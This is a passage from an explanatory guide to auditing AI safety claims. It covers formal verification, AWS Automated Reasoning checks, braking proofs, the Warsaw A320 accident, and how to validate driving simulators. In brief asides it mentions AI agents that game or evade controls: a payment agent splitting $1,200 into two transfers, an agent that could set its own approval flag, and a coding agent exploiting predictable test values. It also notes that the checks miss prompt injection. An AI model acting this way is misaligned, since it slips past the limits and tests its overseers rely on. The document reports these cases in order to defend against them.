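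AWS's Automated Reasoning checks are a good example because the company has published how they work. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) illustrates the method with a park's admission policy. A ticket costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar and use it for up to half the fee, but this reduces the discount to 25%. Finally, there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot replies that it isn't.

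| Step | What happens | Who or what decides | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy into logic | The text becomes variables, such as "is it low season?", and rules that connect them | A language model, with optional correction by people | Judgment |
| 2. Answer into logic | The conversation becomes premises (senior, low season, $35.40) and a claim (entry not allowed) | Three language models, separately | Judgment |
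| 3. Comparison | The system checks whether the three translations mean the same | A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas | Proof that they agree, but not that they are right |
| 4. Verdict | The system checks whether the claim follows from the rules and premises | A solver | Proof |

In step 4, the solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If no such case exists, the verdict is "valid". If the rules and premises contradict the claim, the verdict is "invalid". If the claim could be true or false, the verdict is "satisfiable", and the solver gives an example of each. There are other verdicts for premises that contradict the policy and for text that the language models could not translate consistently.

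For the park, the solver returns "satisfiable", meaning that the senior can stay within the budget. Without credit, the senior pays $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, plus tax, which comes to $35.75 and is over the budget. With credit, the fee is $38.125 before tax, but the senior can cover $15 of it with credit that costs $9. The total including tax is then about $35.34, which is 6 cents under the budget. The chatbot's "no" was therefore wrong, although two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged it correct.

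AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) states that automated reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". This is true only of the last two steps. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, warns that a "valid" verdict covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", and the verdict may be "valid" if no variable records whether the note is fake.

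According to the guide, the checks also don't detect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the AI model in a text, and they ignore statements unrelated to the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. Customers write these short descriptions in ordinary English, and a vague one can make the result wrong even if the logic is correct.

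### What "up to 99% accuracy" was measured on

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (August 2025), doesn't define accuracy or identify the examples behind the figure. AWS also promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025). The nearest published measurement is in the paper by An and colleagues. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted its first version under the same title in November 2025. A buyer can examine that measurement but not the one behind the advertised figure, which may have a different source.

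The test set has 563 questions with answers, based on public documents. The researchers kept 377 correct answers and made most of the wrong ones by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing a yes or no. They ran each item three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

| | Approved as "valid" | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
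| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The paper reports a "soundness" of over 99%, which it defines as follows:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

The 99% in "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is neither the logical soundness of a proof method, which allows no false results, nor accuracy in the ordinary sense. The checks gave the right verdict in 717 cases (169 + 548), or about 42%. They approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, so a buyer who took the claim to mean that they recognise 99% of correct answers would be badly misled. Of the 179 answers they approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong.

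A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues recognise this and report the other figures. They argue that a bank or an airline loses more from a wrong approval than from sending a correct answer to a human agent. That is reasonable if the company has enough agents. A chatbot can also use the solver's examples to revise an answer. With policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the checks approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision.

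In the paper's test, about 8% of approvals were wrong whether the system used the solver with one translation of each answer (27 of 344) or a single AI judge without any logic (35 of 435). The share fell to 5.6% only when three language models had to agree on the translation, which also cut the number of correct answers approved from 317 to 169. On this test, the solver made little difference to how far an approval could be trusted until the system cross-checked the translations. If the solver is sound, the remaining wrong approvals must come from the translations or from wrong labels in the test set.

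These tests used policies that nobody had corrected by hand. In a separate study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction reduced wrong approvals from two to zero and raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44. The study had only 62 test items, and the researchers had used some of them while correcting the policy. They acknowledge that altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. A buyer should therefore repeat the measurement with their own policy and their own chatbot's answers.

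An auditor can read the translations directly. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation* describes a record that contains each translation's premises, claims and confidence score. A high score shows only that the language models agreed, so a person should read a sample of the translations.

Translations of rules into logic can also be tested automatically, without a list of correct translations. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to compare the two logical versions. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the comparison drifted further from their original meaning than rules that passed, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a mistake in the first translation can carry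 through to the second logical version and go undetected.

Some products need a language model only when somebody writes the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions into rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Ordinary software checks the rules for contradictions and for conditions that can never apply, and a language model judges whether the rules match the instructions. A separate program then enforces the rules while the agent works. A request to a payment tool has a field for the amount, so the program can read the amount without interpreting a sentence. If a rule requires approval, the program still has to get the approval from a source that the agent can't edit, because otherwise the agent could enter "approved = yes" itself.

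### What to ask about the AI model

An auditor should ask whether the proof covers the product's AI model, for which inputs the proof holds, and what happens to the proof when the model's weights change.

| Product | AI model inside the proved boundary? | Inputs covered | What the vendor must redo after an update to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network with robustness proofs | Yes | Those within distance e of the listed images | Every proof |
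| ACAS Xu | Yes | The ranges of aircraft positions and speeds in each property | Every proof about the changed network |
| Automated Reasoning checks | No | Text that the policy's variables capture and the language models translate correctly | The tests of the translations |
| Refund checker that reads requests with a language model | No | Every amount and approval, if read correctly | The measurement of misreadings |

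If a vendor says the AI model is inside the boundary, the auditor should ask for the file the verifier checked and compare its fingerprint with that of the file in the product. The files may differ for innocent reasons. For example, engineers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, which produces a different network. The auditor should also ask which processor, precision and batch size (the number of inputs processed at once) the customer will use, and whether the verifier took them into account.

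The vendor should supply the list of starting inputs, the value of e in units a customer can picture, and the number of cases in which the verifier found a counterexample or ran out of time. "We proved robustness for 900 images" means little if the vendor tried 10,000. The auditor can then photograph the same scene on a clear day and a foggy day and measure whether the difference between the photographs is smaller than e.

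Updating the weights creates a new network, and proofs about the old one don't apply to it, even if the new one scores better on every test. A vendor who retrains every month needs to rerun the verifier each time and should be able to show the latest report. A proof about the rules around an AI model can still hold after an update because it doesn't depend on the weights, but the error rate of the model that feeds those rules may change. If another company hosts the model, the contract should require notice before the model changes so that the buyer has time to repeat the tests.

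## What a proof can say about physical behaviour

After the warehouse camera's network outputs "stop", whether the vehicle stops in time depends on its brakes, its tyres and the ground. A proof can cover these only through its environment model, where somebody has described them with numbers and equations.

### Proving that a vehicle stops in time

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries goods across a warehouse yard and detects a stationary obstacle ahead while travelling at speed v. For the first t seconds, the computer is still processing the image and the brakes have not gripped, so the vehicle covers a distance of v × t. The brakes then reduce its speed by b metres per second every second. It takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b). The stopping distance is

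d = v × t + v²/(2b)

The vendor's rule is to brake when the gap to the obstacle equals d, and the theorem is:

for every speed v, if the delay is at most t, the deceleration is at least b, the obstacle stands still and the gap is at least d to begin with, the vehicle travels no farther than the gap

The proof is short. A shorter delay or harder braking can only reduce the two distances, so the vehicle travels at most d after the rule applies. The gap was d at that point, so at worst the vehicle stops just touching the obstacle. A sensible vendor would add a metre of margin.

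With v = 10 m/s (36 km/h), t = 0.5 s and b = 6 m/s², d is 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m. If rain reduces b to 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 5 + 16.7 = 21.7 m. But its software still uses the old value of b, so it starts to brake at 13.3 m and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The theorem is still true, since it covers only decelerations of at least 6 m/s², so rerunning the proof after the collision would reveal no error.

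The rule also relies on the computer reading the gap continuously. If the computer reads it ten times a second, it may get 13.8 m and then 12.8 m, and a program that waits for the gap to equal 13.3 m would never brake. The engineer should write "at or below d" and add the 0.1 seconds between readings to t, which raises d to 14.3 m. A proof would expose this fault if its environment model included the separate readings, but not if the model had continuous readings.

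### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) states that the braking logic followed its design. A proof that the software met that design would therefore not have prevented the accident.

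After landing, an A320 raises spoilers, which are panels that reduce the wings' lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. It also uses reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be dangerous in the air, so the software must decide whether the aircraft has landed. It used these conditions:

- The spoilers could extend if both main landing-gear struts were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
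- The reversers could deploy only if both struts were compressed.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on how fast the wheels were turning. The logic worked well only if an aircraft met these conditions soon after landing.

Air traffic control had warned the crew about windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots added speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked to the right against an expected crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left wheels about 9 seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers were locked until then, and the pilots could not override the lock. The wheel brakes began to work about 4 seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h), and the Commission estimated that it needed roughly another 310 m to stop.

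Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated why the conditions weren't met. The aircraft weighed nearly 59 tonnes, but at 149 knots its wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both struts took 12.6 tonnes. Even after a perfectly level landing, braking would have started about 4 seconds late. The wheels couldn't meet the speed condition either, because the worn tyres slid on about 3 mm of water without spinning up.

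Both terms of the stopping formula were therefore worse than expected. The delay alone used 755 m of runway. The deceleration was about 2.6 m/s² early in the braking and 1.4 m/s² near the end, so no single value of b describes that runway. Leyman puts the friction coefficient of the tyres at about 0.1. On a surface that slippery, the yard vehicle would need about 56 m to stop.

The braking logic was only one factor in the accident. The Main Commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, but added that the aircraft's design and a lack of information in its manual had affected their actions. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 m of runway under the actual conditions, but would have needed 2,745 m without the braking delay, or 2,700 m with a lower approach speed. Either change alone might have kept it on the runway, though only just, so Leyman sees no point in singling out one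 cause.

The Commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. An override could have helped in Warsaw, but it would also let a pilot deploy the reversers in the air by mistake. A designer has to weigh these risks, and a proof about either version of the logic would not show which is safer.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that AI systems in safety-critical roles should nevertheless come with quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. Their proposal has three components. The world model, their name for the environment model, is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or,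 if that is too hard, an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Some researchers argue that testing alone cannot support strong guarantees, because its results apply only to conditions like those tested. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but that record becomes less informative if other drivers get used to the car and start driving more aggressively around it. Attackers also look for inputs that testers missed.

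Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. This is a good argument for calculation, but it also shows how much calculation depends on measurement, since an engineer who calculates the load on a beam still needs to know the strength of the steel.

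The paper ranks world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. One product can use several kinds, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 to build guarantees about physical behaviour from the hardware up, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Chips, sensors and memory would come with proofs based on physics and a way to reveal tampering, and engineers would combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own. They suggest products such as AI chips that work only in a permitted area and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make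 certain pathogens.

### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims for it.

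One reply is to use a cautious world model that covers a range of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest proving safety for a whole set of behaviours. In the yard, the vendor could drop the assumption that the obstacle stands still and let a person walk towards the vehicle at any speed up to w. The vehicle takes t + v/b seconds to stop, so the rule becomes:

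brake when the gap is at or below d + w × (t + v/b)

With w = 2 m/s, this distance is 17.7 m on a dry surface and 29.3 m on a wet one. The vendor doesn't need to predict where anybody will walk, but a cyclist may exceed the limit. The theorem also doesn't cover someone who steps out from behind a lorry 8 m ahead, because the gap is too short from the start. Allowing for a wider set of behaviours makes the vehicle brake earlier and more often, and if the set is wide enough, the vehicle can never move.

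The paper also gives an error bound. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. The bound is about 75% if ε is one in a million, and 99.97% if ε is one in a billion. These figures are pessimistic because many model errors do no harm. But the proof doesn't supply ε, and nobody can establish that it is one in a billion by watching a few thousand steps. An estimate made in dry weather also doesn't apply in wet weather, when the model may be wrong at every step.

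Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because the AI system needs to predict the world only well enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might try. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read.

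Their stronger reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A buyer who relies on 10,000 braking tests on dry ground is also assuming that the yard will stay dry, perhaps without noticing.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that no proof can show that its own environment model is accurate. Even if the vendor calculated b from the depth of the water, somebody would still have to measure the depth.

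Such proofs are still useful. The braking theorem reduces a question about collisions, which are rare and dangerous to test, to a few quantities that an engineer can measure in an afternoon. It also shows how much each one matters. At 10 m/s, an extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1 m to the stopping distance, and a drop in the braking deceleration b from 6 to 5 m/s² adds 1.7 m. If the vehicle hits something, investigators can concentrate on the assumptions and on whether the installed software matches the proof.

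A proof about the physical world is most useful when its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion. Proposed proofs about DNA synthesis differ in this respect. Hatfield-Dodds criticises the idea of proving that a sequence is safe for humans, estimating that it would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a modest version of the idea, in which a DNA synthesis machine cannot make certain pathogens. It also includes an ambitious version, in which an AI system verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

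The ambitious version needs a world model that connects molecular structure with disease, and checking that model would be about as hard as checking the sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. So the objection holds here, at least for now.

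The modest version covers only what the machine accepts and produces, not what happens in somebody's body. The vendor would have to prove that the software checks every order against a list and refuses matches, and show that nobody can bypass the software. Biologists would still be responsible for the list. A customer might still order two harmless-looking fragments on different days and join them, much as the payment agent split $1,200 into two transfers. The brochure should therefore claim only that the proof removes one route to a pathogen.

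### What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now funds

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme has since changed direction, but its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

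In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Under Ammann's revised programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that money goes to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also attributes the change to timely international agreement on a gatekeeper becoming less likely.

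The first applications are in cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each finished system. This combination is sensible because the attackers aren't bound by the assumptions in the proof.

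Despite the change, Ammann still lists physical systems in energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, with guarantees "relative to a formal model", and ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027. But the first projects are in a field where engineers can describe much of the environment exactly, so they will provide little evidence about guarantees for a robot in a crowded room.

Ammann also identifies an unsolved problem for any buyer, which is how someone who did not carry out the verification can know that the proof is about the system in front of them. An auditor can check that two software files are identical by comparing their fingerprints. A vehicle has no such fingerprint, and a mechanic may have fitted different brake pads since it was verified.

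### Turning physical assumptions into measurements

An auditor should go through the environment model and turn each physical assumption into a quantity with a unit and a limit. "The brakes are adequate" is too vague to check, while "at least 6 m/s² from full speed with a full load" is something that a test can contradict. For the simple braking theorem, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | What to measure | Limit | What to ask about the measurement |
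|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle brakes hard enough | Deceleration from 10 m/s with a full load | At least 6 m/s² | Was the yard wet, and were the tyres worn? |
| The system reacts quickly | Time from the first sensor reading at or below d until the brakes grip | At most 0.5 s | Was the shipped computer running all its usual software? |
| The sensor measures the gap correctly | Reported distance minus the distance by tape measure | No more than the margin added to d | Did the tests include darkness, rain and a dirty lens? |
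| The sensor detects people early enough | Distance at which it first reports a person | At least 13.3 m plus the margin | Did anyone crouch or wear dark clothes? |
| The obstacle stands still | Speed of people and vehicles in the yard | 0 m/s | Does anyone walk or cycle there? |

The last row fails in almost any yard, so the buyer should ask for the version of the theorem that allows for movement.

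For every figure, the auditor should then ask who measured it, where and when. A brake manufacturer may have measured 6 m/s² on a dry test track with new tyres. That is valid evidence about the track, but the buyer needs results from their own yard, preferably measured by someone who isn't paid more if the vehicle passes. The date matters because tyres wear and surfaces become polished.

In Warsaw, a delay of a few minutes in the wind data mattered. The wind that the control tower reported to the crew of Flight 2904 would have given them a headwind of about 10 knots. The flight recorder shows an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown, above the manual's limit of 10 knots. The Main Commission found that the tower's data arrived late. The aircraft's instruments displayed the tailwind, but the crew did not act on it.

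The auditor should also compare each limit with what the operating instructions permit. Leyman calculated that the A320's braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather. Airbus's manual allowed 15. The aircraft was about 29 knots too fast as it came over the runway.

If a measurement falls outside a limit assumed in the proof, the buyer may not need a new proof. Suppose 30 braking tests in the wet yard give decelerations between 3.4 and 4.9 m/s². The vendor's figure of 6 is wrong for this customer, but the theorem holds for every speed and every value of b, so the engineers can set b to 3 and recalculate. They can either start braking at 21.7 m, if the sensor sees that far, or limit the speed in the rain to 7.5 m/s, which reduces the stopping distance to 13.1 m.

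Thirty tests can't rule out a worse result in another test, especially if none of the thirty took place on ice. The vendor should include the tested range in the operating conditions, for example "no standing water deeper than 2 mm, and no operation below 3 °C", and the vehicle needs a way to detect when it leaves that range. If the vendor can't attach any measurement to an assumption such as "the world model is sufficiently accurate", the buyer should ask what observation would show that the assumption is false.

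## How to judge results from simulation and test environments

In a simulation test, the product, or part of it, runs in an artificial setting, and the testers compare its behaviour with a pass mark. For example, once engineers have measured how hard the yard vehicle brakes, the vendor can enter the figures into a simulator and run the vehicle's software through thousands of virtual journeys. The simulator can repeatedly make a virtual worker step out from behind a lorry without putting anyone at risk. The pass mark might be that the vehicle stops at least 1 m from the worker.

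A vendor who uses the result to sell the vehicle is making two claims:

1. The product met the pass mark in the simulator.
2. The product would do much the same in the real yard.

The test log can establish the first claim but contains no evidence for the second, which depends on how closely the simulator matches the yard.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the real world and describes two ways it can mislead. A simulator that is less demanding than the real world creates false confidence, because failures of the real product never appear in it. A simulator can also raise false alarms by producing failures that don't happen on a real road. False confidence is the greater danger to buyers, but false alarms can lead engineers to spend weeks repairing a fault that exists only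 in the simulator.

### Which parts the vendor simulated

Some tests replace everything except the product's software. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, physical equipment such as the vehicle's own computer receives simulated inputs, and in a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle drives among virtual people. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels don't specify exactly which parts are real. They divide a test into six components, and a buyer can ask about each. For the yard vehicle, the answers might reveal the following problems:

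| Component | How a simulated version could flatter the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Scenario: the ground, light and weather | The virtual yard has no puddles or low sun |
| Actors: people and other vehicles | Virtual workers always step aside |
| Perception: what the sensors report | The virtual lens is never dirty |
| Localization: where the vehicle thinks it is | The simulator supplies the exact position |
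| Actuation: steering, brakes and movement | The virtual brakes grip at once |
| Control: the computer and driving software | A fast office computer replaces the one in the vehicle |

The problem in the second row arose in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), which simulated one car following another and made the front car brake to find out which situations lead to rear-end collisions. In a pilot run with the simulator's default driver, no cars collided, because that driver keeps a very large gap. The study then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and simulated 4,200 braking events from 700 scenarios. A vendor who had stopped at the pilot could have reported a perfect safety record that was entirely due to the default settings.

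### Verifying and validating the simulator

A simulator's makers have to verify and validate it, as they would any other product. To verify it, they check that the code performs the intended calculation. They can test this with the stopping-distance formula, by which the virtual vehicle should need 13.3 m to stop from 10 m/s on dry ground.

Simulators usually advance time in small steps. If a simulator uses steps of 0.1 seconds and applies the speed at the end of each step to the whole step, the virtual vehicle travels only about 12.8 m. Engineers can detect this error by repeating the run with steps of 0.01 seconds, which brings the distance back to 13.3 m. They should also run the same scenario several times, because some simulators give different results on identical runs.

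Validating the simulator requires comparing its results with real-world measurements. A simulator that returns a stopping distance of exactly 13.3 m has correct code, but its result is still wrong for a wet yard where braking deceleration is only 3 m/s².

Validation starts with choosing the quantities to compare. These should be the ones that decide whether the product passes, such as the distance at which the sensor first detects a person and the gap that remains when the vehicle stops. Realistic pictures are a poor substitute for comparing these quantities. Lambertenghi and colleagues print a camera image beside its simulated version and mark differences in the road markings, vehicles and people, but add that somebody would have to investigate separately whether any of these differences affects the driving.

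Matching the most obvious quantity may also not be enough to make a test realistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) discusses artificial rain for testing vehicle sensors. A rain machine may be set correctly and still produce rain unlike real rain, so testers need to compare the intensity, drop size, drop speed and spatial distribution of the two. They also need to check that the sensors detect the same things in both.

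The next step is to run matched trials, in which the same events happen in reality and in the simulator. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes such trials for a simulator used at Volvo Cars. The engineers pick a representative subset of the scenarios that the simulator is meant to cover and drive them on a test track. They then adjust the simulated scenario until the automated car's set speed and the path of the other vehicle match those on the track. Without this adjustment, an accurate simulator would look wrong if a dummy pedestrian on the track set off half a second late.

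Before anyone sees the results, the engineers should write down how large an error they will tolerate. Suppose the yard vehicle's pass mark in the simulator is a remaining gap of 1 m, and the buyer wants at least 0.5 m in reality. The simulator may then overstate the gap by at most 0.5 m. The trials might turn out like this, with five runs in each row:

| Conditions | Real gap (average) | Simulated gap (average) | Simulator's error |
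|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight, empty vehicle | 2.1 m | 2.3 m | +0.2 m |
| Dry, daylight, full load | 1.6 m | 1.9 m | +0.3 m |
| Dry, dusk, full load | 1.5 m | 1.1 m | −0.4 m |
| Wet, daylight, full load | 0.3 m | 1.8 m | +1.5 m |

The average error is 0.4 m, which is within the tolerance. But the vehicle that comfortably passed in simulated rain stopped 30 cm from the dummy in real rain. The vendor should therefore report errors separately for each condition and, with so few runs, allow for variation between runs. It also matters whether the simulator overstates or understates the gap, because overstating it may hide a collision, while understating it causes false alarms.

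The last step is to state the range in which the match holds. Here that range is a dry yard, so the vendor can't use the simulator as evidence about rain until somebody corrects the friction and runs new wet trials. The trials have to be new because engineers can make almost any simulator fit the trials they used to adjust it. Lambertenghi and colleagues separate the real-world information used to build a method from the evidence used to evaluate it, and a buyer should ask the vendor to do the same.

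Vendors may report how often the simulator and the real test gave the same verdict. This rate can be high even when the simulator misses most of the real failures. Suppose the real vehicle fails 10 of 100 matched trials, and the simulator predicts 4 of these failures and adds 3 false alarms. The verdicts agree in 91 trials, although the simulator missed 6 of the 10 failures. A simulator that never predicted a failure would have agreed in 90.

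Thorough validation is rare even in published research. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported some validation or measurement. Only 61, about a quarter, measured more than one of four things: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and how safe the outcome is. Measuring several still doesn't establish which differences between simulation and reality change whether a system passes a test.

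### Why "a billion simulated miles" says little alone

Developers have good reason to test self-driving cars in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that a company would need hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. A software update can require new evidence, and road tests put people at risk. A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene for every new version of the software.

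A buyer should find out who chose the scenarios and where they came from, because the number of miles doesn't show what happened during them. Engineers tend to think of the dangers they designed the product to handle, but accident reports and the yard's staff may suggest others, such as a worker pulling a pallet backwards.

How the conditions are weighted can change the result just as much. Suppose the vehicle fails 0.1% of encounters in clear daylight and 5% in rain at dusk. If 99% of the simulated encounters are in clear daylight and the rest are in rain at dusk, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. In a yard where a fifth are in rain at dusk, it is about 1.1%, seven times as high. The vendor should give the rate for each condition so that buyers can apply their own weights.

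The vendor may also have tuned the product to the test scenarios. If engineers revise the software after every failed run, it will eventually pass every scenario, perhaps by relying on quirks of the simulator. Krentsel and colleagues note that AI coding agents increase this risk because they produce and test new versions much faster than people do. The agent that exploited the predictable test values in the key-value store was relying on such a quirk. A buyer can check for tuning by writing a few dozen new scenarios and handing them over only after the vendor has frozen the software. If the pass rate falls from 99% to 80%, tuning probably inflated the original figure.

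Some companies propose adding simulated miles to real ones to reach the required mileage. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) argues that this raises the same validation problem as simulating the whole vehicle, because small simulator errors can grow into large differences in the outcome.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, offer a better way to combine the two. Most of these researchers work at Nvidia, which develops driving software as well as chips. They start with *n* matched pairs, each consisting of a real result and a simulated result for the same situation, and use these to estimate how far the simulator is off. They then run *k* further situations in the simulator alone and correct the average accordingly. Under the best weighting of the simulated results, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, is

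variance = (variance from the *n* real tests alone) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. It is 0 if the simulator's scores have no linear relationship with the real ones, and 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step. The formula makes it possible to calculate how many real tests alone would give an equally precise estimate. For 100 matched pairs, the numbers are:

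| Correlation ρ | With 1,000 further simulated runs | With 1 billion further simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 real tests | 110 real tests |
| 0.6 | 149 real tests | 156 real tests |
| 0.9 | 379 real tests | 526 real tests |

With a poor simulator, increasing the number of runs from a thousand to a billion helps about as much as one extra real test. Improving the simulator helps far more, and only matched pairs of simulated and real tests can show how good it is.

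The formula applies to averages, such as the typical distance to the nearest vehicle. It also requires the additional simulated situations to come from the same mix as the real ones, so a vendor can't pad the total with simulations of empty motorways. Luo and colleagues stress that rare extremes and known types of failure need separate tests.

### One driving system on the road and in two simulators

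*Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a small comparison in which the same driving software ran three times in each of three settings. It never failed on the real course but failed all three runs in a standard simulator. When the researchers fed it more realistic images reconstructed from camera recordings, it again never failed, and its path was closer to the one it took on the real course.

The standard simulator was raising false alarms, and better images apparently removed them. But a system that fails in 30% of runs has a 34% chance of passing three in a row (0.7³), so the results are weak evidence about the software's reliability. The comparison also can't show whether the improved simulator would reproduce a real failure, because there were none. The researchers call the results preliminary.

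### The UN rules on virtual testing

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

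One of the two forms the rules take is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. As of December 2026 it is not yet in force, so a vendor can't have an approval under it. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties to the agreement six months to object, and the regulation becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

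The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting such a regulation. A country that decides it can't do so has to explain why.

Older vehicle rules already cover virtual tests. A UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on judging the credibility of virtual tools, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles set criteria for assessing the results. Both are available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

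The new rules are unlikely to give buyers a simple pass mark for simulators. In *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, quotes a report of the March negotiations. Japan's representative explained that the drafts depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and its safety case. A safety case is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Approval would therefore depend heavily on how well an authority examined the manufacturer's argument.

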